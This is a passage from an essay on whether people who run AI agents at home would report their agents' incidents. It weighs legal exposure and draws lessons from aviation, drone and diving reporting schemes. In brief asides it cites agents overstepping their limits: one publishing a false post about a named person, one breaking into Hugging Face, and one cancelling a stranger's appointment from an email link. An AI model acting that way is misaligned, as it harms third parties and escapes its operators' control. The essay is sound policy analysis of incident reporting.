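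If a public figure sued for defamation, an operator who never read the agent's post could use that fact as a defense, because a person cannot easily doubt a statement they have never seen. The defense would help much less against a private person, because letting an agent publish posts about named people without review looks negligent. In California, the operator also could not use the agent's autonomy as a defense. An operator who learns about a false post and leaves it online is in a still weaker position. The main practical obstacle to suing someone like MJ Rathbun's operator is that nobody knows whom to sue, and a leaked report would remove that obstacle.

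An operator can lose an account without anyone proving anything in court. The company only has to decide that the customer broke its terms, which usually hold customers responsible for whatever happens under their accounts. GitHub, for instance, allows automated accounts but makes the person who set one up responsible for its actions. Telling the company that the agent did it may confirm the breach. The Ninth Circuit noted that its ruling did not stop Amazon from controlling access through its terms of service for users. For Ines, losing the email address she has used for fifteen years might well be worse than a modest fine.

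Public shaming requires no proof and allows no appeal. Andrew met with blame and disbelief, and MJ Rathbun's operator avoided being named partly because of Shambaugh's restraint. No authority can waive this penalty, so an operator who fears it needs secrecy.

### How a report becomes evidence

If the stranger sues Ines in an American court, the stranger's lawyer can demand relevant documents from her before the trial, possibly including her copy of the report and any log she attached. The lawyer can also subpoena the organization that received the report, which means legally ordering it to produce evidence. Prosecutors can do the same. A private organization's promise of confidentiality does not usually defeat a subpoena. Boston College promised former paramilitaries from Northern Ireland that their recorded interviews would stay secret until they died, but after subpoenas in 2011, American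 courts made the college hand over some of the interviews for a British police investigation.

Courts generally allow a person's own statements as evidence against them. This is a problem for a reporting scheme, because a useful report is frank about mistakes. An operator who writes "I hadn't thought about what the agent could do with my email" helps a safety analyst, but also helps a lawyer trying to prove negligence.

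In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its agent had broken into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and detailed reports on the incident followed. The law professor Paul Ohm told a Senate hearing that if one replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in any of them, the result would read like an indictment with the defendant's "own confession of guilt." In November California sued the company, calling its conduct a public nuisance and alleging that it had misled the public about its testing (Farrell, 2026, *Open AI hit with lawsuit in California over Hugging Face rogue agent*). State attorneys general are unlikely to take that much interest in Ines, but she would probably write her report alone, without lawyers like OpenAI's to check it.

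A leak could expose her without any court being involved. Somebody could break into the hub's systems, or an employee could forward a report to the wrong person. Removing her name would not help much if the clinic recognized the appointment.

A report adds less evidence than it might seem, though. The agent's log was already on Ines's laptop, and the stranger's lawyer could demand it whether or not she reported. The main danger of a report is that it gives somebody a reason to look. A report dated Wednesday may even help her by supporting her claim that she did not know on Tuesday. Silence has legal risks too. If Ines expects a lawsuit and deletes the log, a court may penalize her for destroying evidence.

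### When does reporting pay?

*Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) presents an economic model of when people will report their own offenses. An authority randomly investigates each person with probability p, and anyone it finds to have done something harmful pays a penalty s. People can also confess, in which case they pay a different penalty, r, and the authority does not investigate them.

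Someone who cares only about the average cost will confess if the penalty for confessing, r, is no more than the chance of an investigation, p, times the penalty an investigation would bring, s. If s is $20,000 and p is 2 percent, staying silent costs $400 on average, so people will confess only if r is $400 or less. If the authority sets r at exactly $400, harmful behavior costs people the same on average as before, so they are no more likely to engage in it, but the authority saves the expense of investigating those who have confessed. People who dislike risk also benefit, because they pay a small certain amount instead of facing a small chance of a large one.

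No-fault reporting goes further by aiming to reduce r to zero. In Kaplow and Shavell's model, this would lower the expected penalty for harmful behavior and so encourage more of it. But the model does not count what people learn from reports, and that learning is the purpose of a no-fault scheme. Whether the lessons are worth some loss of deterrence depends partly on which conduct the scheme protects.

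Their reporter also differs from Ines in another way. Their reporter confesses to the authority that imposes the penalty and pays for certain. Ines would report confidentially, and would pay only if somebody identified her. The following test adapts the idea to her situation. It is a simplified illustration, and its numbers are invented. An operator gains by reporting if

b + pwF > (1 − p)q(1 − w)F + c

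where

- F is the total penalty that the operator faces if someone identifies them, with everything converted into money
- p is the chance that someone identifies them anyway, without a report
- q is the chance that the report exposes an operator who would otherwise have been safe
- w is the share of the penalty that the scheme waives for people who reported
- c is the cost of the effort of reporting
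- b is any benefit the operator gets from reporting.

The left side is what the operator gains by reporting, which is the benefit b plus avoiding part of the penalty if they would have been identified anyway. The right side is what they lose, which is the effort of reporting plus the risk that the report itself leads to the part of the penalty the scheme does not waive.

Suppose the total penalty is $20,000, the operator has a 2 percent chance of being identified anyway, the report has a 5 percent chance of exposing them, the effort of reporting is worth $25, and there is no other benefit. Without a waiver, reporting costs the operator $1,005 on average, of which $980 comes from the added risk of exposure. A full waiver removes that risk and also the $400 average penalty the operator would face without reporting, so reporting leaves them $375 better off after the $25 of effort. Reporting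 breaks even when about 73 percent of the penalty is waived. The table shows how this threshold changes with the two probabilities.

| Chance of being identified anyway (p) | Chance that the report exposes the operator (q) | Waiver needed before reporting pays |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5% | About 17% |
| 2% | 5% | About 73% |
| 2% | 0% | About 6% |
| 0.1% | Any | Even a full waiver is not enough |

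If the report cannot expose the operator, the waiver needed to make reporting worthwhile falls from 73 percent to 6 percent, because it then has to make up only for the $25 of effort. Secrecy matters because no single body can waive the whole penalty. Suppose that $6,000 of the $20,000 is compensation owed to a victim, and that the scheme does not waive civil claims. The waiver can then be at most 70 percent, and reporting leaves the operator $39 worse off. Reducing the chance that the report exposes the operator from 5 to 4 percent would make reporting worthwhile again.

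Ines is in the last row of the table. The clinic's records show an ordinary cancellation, so she may reasonably put the chance of anyone identifying her at one in a thousand. At those odds, a full waiver is worth $20 to her, less than the $25 that reporting costs. A waiver, however generous, is worth little to people who expect never to be found. Raising the penalty for silence, as hit-and-run laws do for drivers, would also have little effect at such low odds. Shortening the form would be easier. If reporting took $15 worth of effort, or gave Ines $10 worth of useful advice about her settings, a full waiver would be enough.

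The test assumes that operators know the numbers and calculate from them, but real operators may report because their conscience bothers them. Andrew and MJ Rathbun's operator both came forward, at least in part, without any promise of protection. An operator whose agent has done something baffling may also report out of curiosity, to get help finding out why. Both motives could count toward b. Nobody has measured them in this group, but setting b at zero probably understates some operators' willingness to report.

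Fear can have the opposite effect. People often worry about a small chance of disaster far more than its average cost would justify, so a 5 percent risk of exposure might deter someone who would, on average, be better off reporting. Operators also act on what they believe about the law, and most have probably never heard of the CFAA's intent requirement. Ines might wrongly think that she has committed a crime, or that she cannot owe the stranger anything because the software made the decision. A clear explanation of what each claim requires might persuade some frightened operators to report, though it could also show others that they have more to lose than they thought.

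## Why do pilots report their own mistakes?

People who fly or work in American aviation send NASA about 10,000 confidential safety reports in a typical month, and many describe the writer's own mistake. Some come from private pilots, who have no employer to encourage them. The scheme has run for 50 years. Its success is due partly to its rules and partly to the circumstances of flying, which would be much harder than the rules to reproduce for somebody like Ines.

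### How the American system began

On December 1, 1974, TWA Flight 514 was approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, in cloud. The crew misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control, descended too early and hit a mountaintop. All 92 people on board died. Investigators found that a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. United had told its own pilots about it, but according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), airlines had no system for passing such details to one another.

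The FAA set up a voluntary reporting program in the spring of 1975, but the agency also fines pilots and suspends their licenses. Incident reporting schemes had existed since the 1940s and had mostly disappointed. *Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* explains that people hesitated to describe their own errors to an authority that could discipline them. So the FAA asked NASA, which had experts on human error and no power to punish pilots, to collect the reports instead. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened on April 15, 1976. The FAA pays for it and provides the legal protection.

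### One report from start to finish

NASA's *General Aviation in Complex Airspace* (2026), an issue of the system's monthly newsletter, includes a report by a private pilot who was flying alone up the California coast in a small single-engine aircraft. The pilot was approaching the airspace around Monterey, which pilots may enter only after making radio contact with controllers. The pilot called at least four times and got no reply, then descended to 1,300 feet to pass under the outer ring, which starts at 1,500 feet. To stay within gliding distance of land while flying low, the pilot turned to follow the shoreline and strayed half a mile into the inner core, where the controlled airspace extends to the ground. The pilot turned around and was out again in about a minute.

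A report like this starts with a form, on paper or online. The identification strip at the top holds the reporter's name and contact details. Below it are questions about things such as the weather and the equipment, then a space for the reporter to describe what happened. When the form arrives, NASA stamps it with the date and time. Two analysts read it within five working days and decide how much further work it needs, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. The analysts are experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics, so they can usually tell when a detail is missing, and they may phone the reporter to ask about it.

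They also check for crimes and accidents, which the scheme does not protect. NASA forwards these reports with the names still on them. Reports of crimes go to the Justice Department and the FAA, and reports of accidents go to the FAA and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents.

The Monterey report involved neither, so NASA would have detached the strip and mailed it back to the pilot without keeping a copy. The pilot then has proof of having reported, and NASA no longer knows who the pilot is. The report is confidential while analysts might still need to ask questions and anonymous afterwards, which avoids the usual drawbacks of anonymity. This also removes much of the danger from subpoenas, because a court can't make NASA hand over a name it no longer has. FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the circular that sets out the current rules,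 states that nobody has breached the system's confidentiality under NASA's management. The FAA isn't a neutral judge of its own program, but a pilot whose name had leaked would have had good reason to complain publicly.

Analysts also remove identifying details from the story itself, and how much they remove depends on the lesson. In another report in the same newsletter, about a Cessna that came close to a Boeing 747, "ZZZ" replaces the airport names. The Monterey report keeps its place names, altitudes and radio frequency because readers need them to learn about that stretch of coast. It leaves out the date and the aircraft's registration, so it would be hard to trace.

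Next, analysts assign standard codes to the reports they have chosen for full analysis. One record, for example, has entries for workload, training and a communication breakdown between flight crew members. If several people reported the same event, the analysts combine their reports into a single record. NASA adds the finished record to a public database and destroys the original reports. It keeps a broad classification of every report it receives, but enters only the selected ones into the database.

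If a report describes a fixable hazard, NASA sends an alert to whoever is responsible for it, but can't order them to act. *ASRS Reporting*, Koteskey's presentation for private pilots, gives the example of a concrete area beside a runway in Los Angeles that looked like a taxiway but led nowhere. The airport replied that its markings met the standards, but it would enlarge the painted X and move it closer to the runway. NASA has sent about 8,150 alerts since 1976, or about one for every 280 reports.

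The Monterey pilot also suggested installing a radio relay on a ridge south of Carmel, where reception had been poor for years. The pilot admitted losing track of the airspace boundaries and regretted not climbing over the whole area. An FAA inspector could have established from a radar track that the aircraft entered the airspace, but probably not that the pilot had been calling on the radio beforehand and getting no answer.

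### What the FAA promises in return

The FAA's first promise is that it will not ask NASA for reports and will not use a report, or information derived from one, in any enforcement action, except where crimes or accidents are involved. A federal regulation contains the same ban.

This alone would not have helped the Monterey pilot much. The aircraft was broadcasting its position throughout, so the FAA could have had all the evidence it needed without the report. The second promise, a penalty waiver, covers this situation. According to the circular, the FAA will impose neither a civil penalty nor a suspension of the pilot's certificate if

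- the violation was "inadvertent and not deliberate"
- it did not involve a crime, an accident, or an FAA action that reveals a lack of qualification or competency
- no FAA enforcement action has found that the person committed a violation in the five years before the event
- the person can prove that they sent NASA a written report within ten days of the violation, or of the date when they became aware of it or should have.

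The waiver removes the penalty, but the FAA can still formally find that the pilot broke the rules. That finding would rule out another waiver for the next five years. Reporting alone doesn't use up the waiver, so a pilot can report ten mistakes that the FAA never pursues without losing it. The FAA also doesn't mention revocation, the complete loss of the certificate, in its promise.

The ten-day limit can start when the person finds out about the mistake, so Ines's ten days would begin on Wednesday, when she read the log. If she had left the log unread for a month, it would matter under the FAA's wording whether she should have known sooner.

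"Inadvertent" is the condition that causes trouble. The law firm Shackelford describes a case in which the NTSB, which also hears pilots' appeals, found that a pilot's conduct was neither deliberate nor inadvertent. In 1982 the Ninth Circuit explained the difference using a coffee cup. Knocking over a cup when you turn suddenly is inadvertent, but if you put the cup on the very edge of a table, the spill is not inadvertent even though you didn't want it, because you chose where to put the cup. In the same way, a pilot who misreads an altimeter has acted inadvertently, but a pilot who chooses not to look at it has not. The Monterey pilot sounds more like the one who misreads the altimeter. Ines would have a harder time under this test because, although she did not choose to cancel a stranger's appointment, she did choose to let software clear her calendar without asking her.

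The exclusion of accidents matters even more for any comparison with AI agents. In aviation, an accident normally means that someone died or was seriously injured, or that an aircraft was substantially damaged. The protection therefore covers rule-breaking, near misses and minor harm, but not cases where a victim is likely to have a large claim. It gives no immunity from civil claims. A lost physiotherapy appointment would fall well below the threshold for an accident, but an agent that deleted a clinic's patient records might meet the threshold in an equivalent scheme.

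### Who sends the reports

In its early days the ASRS received about 400 reports a month. In 2023 it averaged 8,841, and in June 2026 it received 11,992. Pilots for airlines and air taxi companies sent 48 percent of the June reports. Pilots in general aviation sent 1,896, or 16 percent, the same share as in February. General aviation includes corporate jet crews as well as people who fly for pleasure, so private flyers must account for less than 16 percent.

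The growth in the total does not necessarily show that individuals have become more willing to report. Many airlines run internal reporting programs, and the FAA lets organizations forward copies of those reports to NASA electronically. An airline employee who fills in one company form may therefore add to NASA's count without choosing to report to NASA. Private pilots have no company to do this for them, so the general aviation figure, though smaller, is a better guide to what people do when reporting is entirely up to them.

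### Europe's rule against punishing honest mistakes

The European Union took a different approach in Regulation 376/2014, which has applied since November 2015 and has a mandatory and a voluntary channel. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and certain others must report specified types of event, normally within 72 hours of learning about them. Private pilots of light aircraft must also report, but from a shorter list of events. Anyone in aviation can report other things through the voluntary channel. Reports go to the person's employer or to a body the national government has chosen, often the aviation authority itself, so they don't have to go to an outside body like NASA.

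In return, the regulation requires a "just culture." The Netherlands Public Prosecution Service's *Report on the Aviation Symposium* (2024) summarizes this as one that does not punish people for behavior appropriate to their training and experience, but does not tolerate deliberate violations or gross negligence. In his foreword to the Global Aviation Information Network's *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), the psychologist James Reason wrote that aviation moved away from the older idea of a "no-blame" culture because that idea failed to confront people who willfully and repeatedly behaved dangerously, and offered no way to tell them apart from people who had made an honest error. Drawing this line need not exclude many reports, since Reason wrote that organizations that had tried to draw it judged only around 10 percent of the actions that contributed to bad events to be culpable.

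One way to draw the line is the substitution test, which asks whether somebody else with similar training and experience might have done the same thing in the same situation. The people applying the test have to ignore the outcome, which is difficult. In *Drawing the Line*, a paper for the Dutch parliament, the psychologist Hudson warns that people who know the outcome of an event tend to assume that those involved should have seen it coming.

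Under the regulation, governments must not take proceedings over an unpremeditated or inadvertent violation that they know about only because someone reported it. If a European authority also sees the violation on radar, this protection no longer applies. The rule therefore reduces only the risk that reporting itself creates. The American waiver also helps people who would have been caught anyway, and is most useful to them. The European protection is also subject to national criminal law, so much depends on how prosecutors usually act.

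In the Netherlands, prosecutors and aviation organizations meet four times a year to discuss real cases and decide whether they might involve gross negligence, according to LVNL (2024), the Dutch air traffic control agency. Even when a prosecution is allowed, prosecutors can't use a report as evidence against the person who wrote it. LVNL says there have been no prosecutions in commercial aviation for more than ten years.

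The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2020) credits the regulation with increasing the number and quality of reports. But the regulation combined a duty to report with protection for reporters, so it is unclear which made the difference. Two countries had changed their treatment of reporters earlier, and their experience gives some idea of the effect of protection.

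### Denmark: secrecy lost and restored

Danish pilots had been reporting incidents voluntarily for years when, in 1997, a freedom of information request forced the aviation authority to reveal what was in the reports. By 1998 the number of reports had fallen to half its 1996 level, according to *Learning from Incidents*, a presentation by one of the authority's directors (Christensen, 2007). In 2001 parliament unanimously changed the law to make it illegal for pilots not to report incidents and for the authority to disclose the reports. The change also barred prosecutors from using a report as the basis for a case against the person who filed it.

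Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003) describes the system's first two years. Reports of operational events, most of which had previously come from pilots, rose by more than 75 percent. In 2002 the authority received 3,617 reports of all kinds, in a country with a little over 6,000 license holders.

The largest increase was among air traffic controllers, who filed 15 reports in the year before the new system and 980 in its first year, according to the Global Aviation Information Network. Most of the 980 were about types of event that controllers hadn't reported before. Hudson cites the head of incident investigation at the Danish air traffic agency, who explained that controllers had previously reported only losses of separation, in which aircraft come closer together than the rules allow. Reports of those roughly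 tripled, from about 15 a year to between 40 and 50.

Even the tripling has several possible causes. The new duty to report might have increased reporting even if the risk of punishment had not changed. So might the air traffic agency's large briefing campaign, its introduction of electronic reporting, or its new department of six investigators and recording specialists, who told controllers what had come of their reports. It is unlikely that Danish airspace suddenly became three times as dangerous, particularly as air traffic fell in many countries after the attacks of September 11, 2001.

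New Zealand provides some evidence that a duty to report is not enough. Reporting was mandatory there too, but the law still made carelessness an offense, and the aviation authority believed this was why many people hesitated to report. This was only the authority's impression, but it fits with the Danish briefings, where controllers worried mostly about confidentiality and punishment.

The rise in pilots' reports may have been largely a recovery. A number that falls by half and then rises by 75 percent ends at 88 percent of its original level. If Danish reports had stayed at their 1998 level until the new law, and the two counts cover similar events, the law may have done little more than restore the reports that pilots had stopped filing because of disclosure.

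The fall after 1997 is therefore the more informative part of the Danish case. Nobody had introduced or removed a duty to report, and the penalties for breaking aviation rules had not changed, but pilots and airlines had lost secrecy. The fall may have had other causes too, since accident investigators also stopped passing supplementary information to the authority. But airlines did complain about the disclosure at the time.

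### The Netherlands: three controllers in court

On December 10, 1998, a Delta Air Lines Boeing 767 was taking off from Amsterdam's Schiphol airport when a Boeing 747 under tow crossed the runway ahead of it. The Delta crew stopped in time and nobody was hurt. In 2000 prosecutors charged three air traffic controllers. In the final verdict, in November 2002, the court found them guilty but imposed no punishment, partly because their working conditions had made such incidents harder to prevent.

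The air traffic agency reported that controllers filed half as many incident reports after the prosecution, according to a 2004 FlightGlobal article. The agency still describes the case as one of the few documented examples of a prosecution reducing safety reporting. Nearly all of the evidence comes from the agency, which was campaigning for legal protection for its controllers.

Houtman's master's thesis, *What is the Relationship between the increased use of the Penal Code* (2009), draws on 57 interviews and 35 questionnaires. Houtman had spent about 20 years in the Dutch aviation police before moving to the air traffic agency. A chart in the thesis shows controllers' reports of both severe and less severe incidents falling in 2001, but the agency now dates the fall to after the convictions in 2002. If the chart is right, the fall began before the final verdict, and the controllers' colleagues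 were reacting to the court case rather than to its outcome.

A general decline in air traffic might also have reduced the number of incidents in 2001, but it would have affected other countries too. An official at Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organization, told FlightGlobal that reporting had not dropped in the same way across Europe. This supports a local cause, although Eurocontrol's central reporting system was too new for a very reliable comparison.

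Pilots were less affected than the controllers. Houtman asked two Dutch airlines whose crews had been criminally investigated after accidents; one investigation led to a prosecution. Neither airline had seen a drop in reports that it attributed to the case. One had run a campaign to encourage reporting, and conceded that this might have hidden an effect. Houtman suggests that controllers were more affected because they meet many colleagues during a shift and have more chance to talk, whereas a pilot spends the day with one other person.

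The interviews also suggest that fear of prosecution only partly explains why people don't report. Pilots and controllers said they feared it, but they seldom gave it as their first reason. They also mentioned shame and the inconvenience of reporting. Hudson adds that people may not bother to report if they expect nothing to change.

The two countries provide reasonable evidence that people who already report will do so less if they see reports published or colleagues prosecuted. The evidence that protection can start reporting where there was none is weaker. The closest example is Denmark's controllers, but they got a legal duty to report, an easier form and a team of investigators at the same time as protection. Whether protection can start reporting is the more important question for people who run AI agents at home, because they have no existing habit of reporting.

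### Why more reports need not mean more danger

The number of reports is the number of reportable events multiplied by uptake, the share of those events that pilots report. Suppose pilots stray into controlled airspace 1,000 times one year and report 5 percent of these events. The next year they stray 600 times but report 15 percent. The number of reports rises from 50 to 90 although flying has become safer. Someone who saw only the reports would wrongly conclude that flying had become more dangerous, and nobody could correct the error without knowing either the number of events or the uptake.

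Something like this may have happened in the United States in 2023. Reports to NASA from all sources rose by 11 percent. General aviation accidents fell from 4.3 to 3.86 per 100,000 flight hours, according to AVweb's *GA Accident Rates Fall, Flights Increase*. The two figures cover different groups of pilots, and a single year proves little, but they show that reports and accidents can move in opposite directions. Accident rates are more trustworthy than report counts because accidents are hard to hide and the rates account for hours flown.

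A fall in reports is just as hard to interpret. In Denmark, reported runway incursions, in which an aircraft or vehicle is on a runway when it shouldn't be, mainly involved leisure flyers at a single airport with a complicated layout. The authority launched a safety campaign in autumn 2002 that included flying clubs. Reported incursions by private aircraft rose from 23 in 2002 to 52 in 2003, then fell every year until they reached 9 in 2006. The campaign probably led pilots to notice and report more incursions at first, and then helped them avoid incursions. The total number of Danish reports stayed at about 3,700 a year over the period, so pilots hadn't generally lost interest in reporting.

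The American charter industry faces the same uncertainty. The Air Charter Safety Foundation's *2025 ASAP Annual Safety Overview* describes a decline in its members' reports as encouraging, but says the foundation will watch for "reporting fatigue." The foundation counted 2,079 reports of 1,458 events, so a change in the number of reports may partly reflect how many crew members report the same event.

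Another problem is that people choose what to report. Houtman found that pilots and controllers tended to report incidents that recording equipment would have revealed anyway. Hudson describes a study at a petrochemical company where workers mainly reported near misses involving faulty equipment and design, while the company's accidents more often involved organizational problems. The researchers thought that workers reported what they believed somebody could fix. A database of such reports might contain many about radios and few about tired pilots, and nobody could tell from it which of the two causes more accidents. NASA also does not check whether the reports are true.

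Reports are still useful despite this. One report was enough to show that a patch of concrete in Los Angeles looked like a taxiway, however many pilots it had confused. Charles Billings, whom Koteskey quotes, thought that the value of incident reports lay in careful study of the stories and not in counting events. A report from Ines could likewise show that agents follow cancellation links in other people's mail, but even a hundred such reports would not show how often they do.

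### How pilots differ from people who run agents

Like Ines, a private pilot alone in a small aircraft is using powerful equipment in their own time and may be the only person who knows why something went wrong. But the FAA can suspend the pilot's certificate, a penalty that pilots care about. By offering to waive it, this one authority can remove most of what a pilot fears after a minor violation. Ines has no license, and no single body could make her a comparable promise.

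Pilots also know that somebody may be watching. The Monterey pilot's report mentions the transponder, the position broadcasts and that controllers never called back. A pilot who has just crossed a boundary on radar may reasonably expect a letter from the FAA, and can get some protection by spending half an hour on a form. Ines expects never to be found, so the same offer would mean little to her. AI agents have no real equivalent of radar. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that investigators need a record of the sequence of reasoning steps, tool uses and memory reads over which an agent incident unfolds. When an agent is run at home, often only the operator has that record.

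Pilots have a more personal reason to care about each other's mistakes because they are in the aircraft. A pilot who reads about a misleading taxiway might avoid a crash next month. When Ines's agent makes a mistake, someone else loses an appointment, so she gains much less from reading about other operators' errors.

Just culture would also be harder to apply to Ines. Assessors have to decide whether a person acted in a way that fits their training and experience, and in aviation they can consult syllabuses, examinations and records of hours flown. Ines has had no training, and there is no agreed standard for what a competent operator would have done. Depending on how strict they were, assessors could excuse almost anything she did or call her reckless for running the agent at all.

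Finally, pilots learn from other pilots that reporting is normal. NASA's newsletter has published their stories since 1979 and had more than 33,000 email subscribers in 2023. Its anniversary issue advises readers, "When in Doubt, Fill it Out!" New pilots have to take lessons, so an instructor can tell them about the form before they need it. Anyone can install OpenClaw without speaking to another person, so a reporting scheme for operators would need another way to tell them it exists.

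## Do hobbyists and other private individuals report?

Like a weekend drone flyer, and unlike an airline pilot, Ines uses powerful technology in her own time, with no employer to hand her a form when something goes wrong. The closest evidence on what she might do comes from drone hobbyists, sport divers and people who witness drug overdoses, all of whom have some protected way to come forward. Drone hobbyists hardly ever report, but divers have been reporting to their club since the early 1960s. Laws that protect people who call for help at an overdose have had mixed results, and the studies of these laws are most useful for their findings on awareness and trust.

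### Three drone reports in a year

CHIRP, a British charity, collects safety reports from people in aviation and shipping, and it has a form for drone flyers. ARPAS-UK's *CHIRP*, a notice from the drone industry's trade association, describes the scheme as confidential but not anonymous. CHIRP promises in an issue of its drone newsletter, *Automated flight programmes need extra planning* (2026), to delete all personal details once it has finished with a report. According to sUAS News' *UK* (2021), commercial drone flyers should report to their companies first, so the scheme matters most to flyers who have no company. CHIRP can offer them only confidentiality, because a charity cannot waive a regulator's penalties.

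In the year to March 2025, CHIRP received 477 aviation reports, of which three were about drones (CHIRP's *Annual Report 2024/25* (2025)). Britain had 365,271 active registered drone flyers in June 2024, according to the regulator's figures in ARPAS-UK's *CAP3035*. That is about one report for every 122,000 flyers. The rate for hobbyists may be even lower, since professionals could have filed some or all of the three reports. CHIRP had too few drone reports to draw conclusions from them.

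Reporting was low for more than one year. The December 2024 newsletter, which ARPAS-UK's *CHIRP Drone/UAS #12* summarizes, included report number 32. The June 2026 issue had reached number 41, and its editors added a case from the official accident investigators to the three reports from CHIRP's own files (CAA's *CHIRP Drone/UAS FEEDBACK Edition 16* (2026)). If CHIRP numbers its reports consecutively, it received about nine in 18 months. One of them is titled "I forgot my Drone was in the Sky," so at least one flyer was willing to report an embarrassing mistake.

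Ignorance of the scheme can explain at most part of why so few hobbyists report. Airscope's *CHIRP* reproduces the scheme's launch notice, which warned that people who fly for leisure may know nothing about aviation or how to report. But CHIRP's drone newsletter had a circulation of 30,600, and the charity received one drone report for every 10,200 copies. Its general aviation newsletter went to 54,000 people, and general aviation produced 21 reports, or one for every 2,600 copies. Circulation is a crude measure of readership, but the charity offered both groups the same secrecy and received about four times as many reports per copy from people who fly aboard their aircraft.

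In early 2022 the UK's aviation regulator, the CAA, sent a safety survey to 277,245 drone flyers and owners, and 32,933 of them (12 percent) replied within two weeks. Answering a survey is easier than confessing to a mistake, but the response suggests that a reporting scheme could collect more information by writing to everyone it covers than by waiting for people to find a form.

### The same protection as a pilot, but few takers

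American drone flyers are offered better terms. NASA added a drone form to its reporting system in 2021 and explicitly invites recreational flyers to use it. On the form, NASA promises to return the strip that identifies the reporter and cites the same protection pilots have, a ban on FAA use of the reports. Hobbyists have no pilot's certificate for the FAA to suspend, but the agency can fine them, so its penalty waiver has some value to them.

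By June 2024 NASA had received 692 reports involving drones. *ASRS for Unmanned Aviation Systems*, a presentation by Hooey, the system's director, shows that 340 of them came from drone operators. Of the 265 reports that NASA had fully processed, 25 percent came from recreational flyers. If the same share applies to all 340, hobbyists sent about 85 reports in a little over three years, or 26 a year. General aviation crews sent NASA more than twice that yearly number on an average day in June 2026.

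Nobody knows exactly how many Americans fly drones for fun. The FAA's register listed about 388,000 recreational drones in October 2024, but drones under 250 grams are exempt from registration. The FAA had also recorded 883,094 certificates from the safety test for recreational flyers, though some certificate holders have presumably stopped flying or never started. The table uses both figures to give a range.

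| Group and scheme | Reports a year | Size of the group | Reports a year per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All British drone flyers, CHIRP | 3 | 365,271 registered flyers | 0.08 |
| American hobbyists, NASA | About 26 | 388,000 drones to 883,000 test certificates | 0.3 to 0.7 |
| American commercial flyers, NASA | About 54 | 415,635 certified remote pilots | 1.3 |

American hobbyists seem to report roughly four to eight times as often as British drone flyers in general. The FAA's waiver may be part of the reason. But the comparison is weak, because it rests on only three British reports and because British flyers who don't mind giving their names can report elsewhere. Even with the waiver, fewer than one American hobbyist in 10,000 reports in a year, so protection modeled on the pilots' scheme has not led hobbyists to report nearly as often as pilots do.

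Commercial flyers report more often than hobbyists, though they probably also fly more. They had to pass an exam, and they have a certificate to lose. 80 percent of the people whose reports NASA had processed held that commercial certificate, so some of the "recreational" reporters must have been certificate holders flying for fun. Reports from people with no more training than Ines are even rarer.

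These rates are per person. They do not show what share of problem flights get reported, because nobody knows how many drone flights go wrong. A ten-minute flight over an empty field may produce nothing worth reporting, and a hobbyist who drifts into restricted airspace may never find out. Two flyers who reported to NASA could do so only because they had learned of their mistakes. One said they had exceeded the 400-foot height limit because the drone displayed its altitude in meters. The other had wrongly believed that a drone under 250 grams needed no permission to fly in controlled airspace.

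The drone reports that do arrive resemble in some ways the reports agent operators might file. Among the 275 drone reporters who chose a contributing factor, 161 selected equipment or software and 125 selected human factors (some chose both). One reporter complained that a manufacturer's software let drones take off in restricted airspace around airports, and feared that other flyers would assume the software had checked the airspace. Ines similarly trusted her agent to identify which appointments were hers to cancel. Blaming the product may be self-serving, but it can also reveal a fault that affects thousands of other people.

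Nearly half of the 692 reports came from crews of ordinary aircraft. NASA issued an alert about crop-spraying drones after several agricultural pilots reported near collisions. One of them had touched the ground while dodging a drone and flown away with corn on the wing. By reporting, those pilots were protecting their own lives. A drone flyer standing in a field has much less at stake, and so does Ines at her laptop.

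### Why divers tell their club

The British Sub-Aqua Club (BSAC), the governing body for sport diving in the United Kingdom, has published reports on diving incidents since the early 1960s (BSAC, *Time to reflect and report*, 2019). *Annual Diving Incident Report 2024* (Watson and Peddie, 2025) recorded 331 incidents for the year, 239 in the UK and 92 overseas. Twelve people died in the UK incidents. The 2023 total was 355 (BSAC, *Incident report released for 2023*). The number of UK incidents has stayed much the same since 2014, apart from a dip during the pandemic.

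Besides divers' own reports, the club gets records from the coastguard, lifeboat crews, other training organizations and the military, and it pays a service to monitor the press. It then compares dates, places and descriptions to remove duplicates. BSAC states on its website that the "vast majority" of reports come from individuals, while Watson and Peddie write more cautiously that a "substantial portion" comes through the club's online forms. The total of 331 and the three drone reports are therefore not comparable measures of willingness to confess, because a diver who needs a helicopter will appear in the figures whether or not they fill in a form.

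Anyone who saw a diving incident can report it to the British Sub-Aqua Club (BSAC), which wants reports of near misses as well as injuries (BSAC's *When you should report a diving incident*). Reporters don't have to give any personal details. The club publishes a short narrative of each incident with the month and a reference number, but leaves out names and exact locations. It gives outside researchers only anonymized data (BSAC's *Does the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) apply to Incident Reporting?*).

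A club has some advantages over a regulator here. It cannot prosecute anyone, and because it trains divers, it can use what they report in its courses, where members can see the results. Since 2010, for example, reporters have become better at recognizing immersion pulmonary oedema, a dangerous build-up of fluid in the lungs that doctors had usually identified before. Watson and Peddie also picked out 18 cases over two years in which divers lost control because air moved into the feet of their drysuits, and used them to recommend better training and better-fitting suits. The club's report leaves out commercial diving, which is the responsibility of Britain's Health and Safety Executive, a regulator that can prosecute.

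Reporting also benefits members directly. They must promptly tell the club's insurers about any incident that might lead to a claim by someone else, and BSAC explains that sending in the incident form meets this duty. In terms of the earlier cost-benefit test, this raises the benefit of reporting, b, without waiving any penalty. But using the form to notify an insurer seems to conflict with the club's promise not to share submitted reports with any third party. Perhaps the club passes on only that an incident happened, but a worried diver would want to know exactly what the insurer sees.

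Like Boston College's promise, the club's might not hold up against a subpoena, so divers who report are relying mostly on their trust in the club. On an older form page, BSAC appealed to fear as well as generosity, warning that trying to hide the truth after a death or serious accident might lead to "serious legal trouble".

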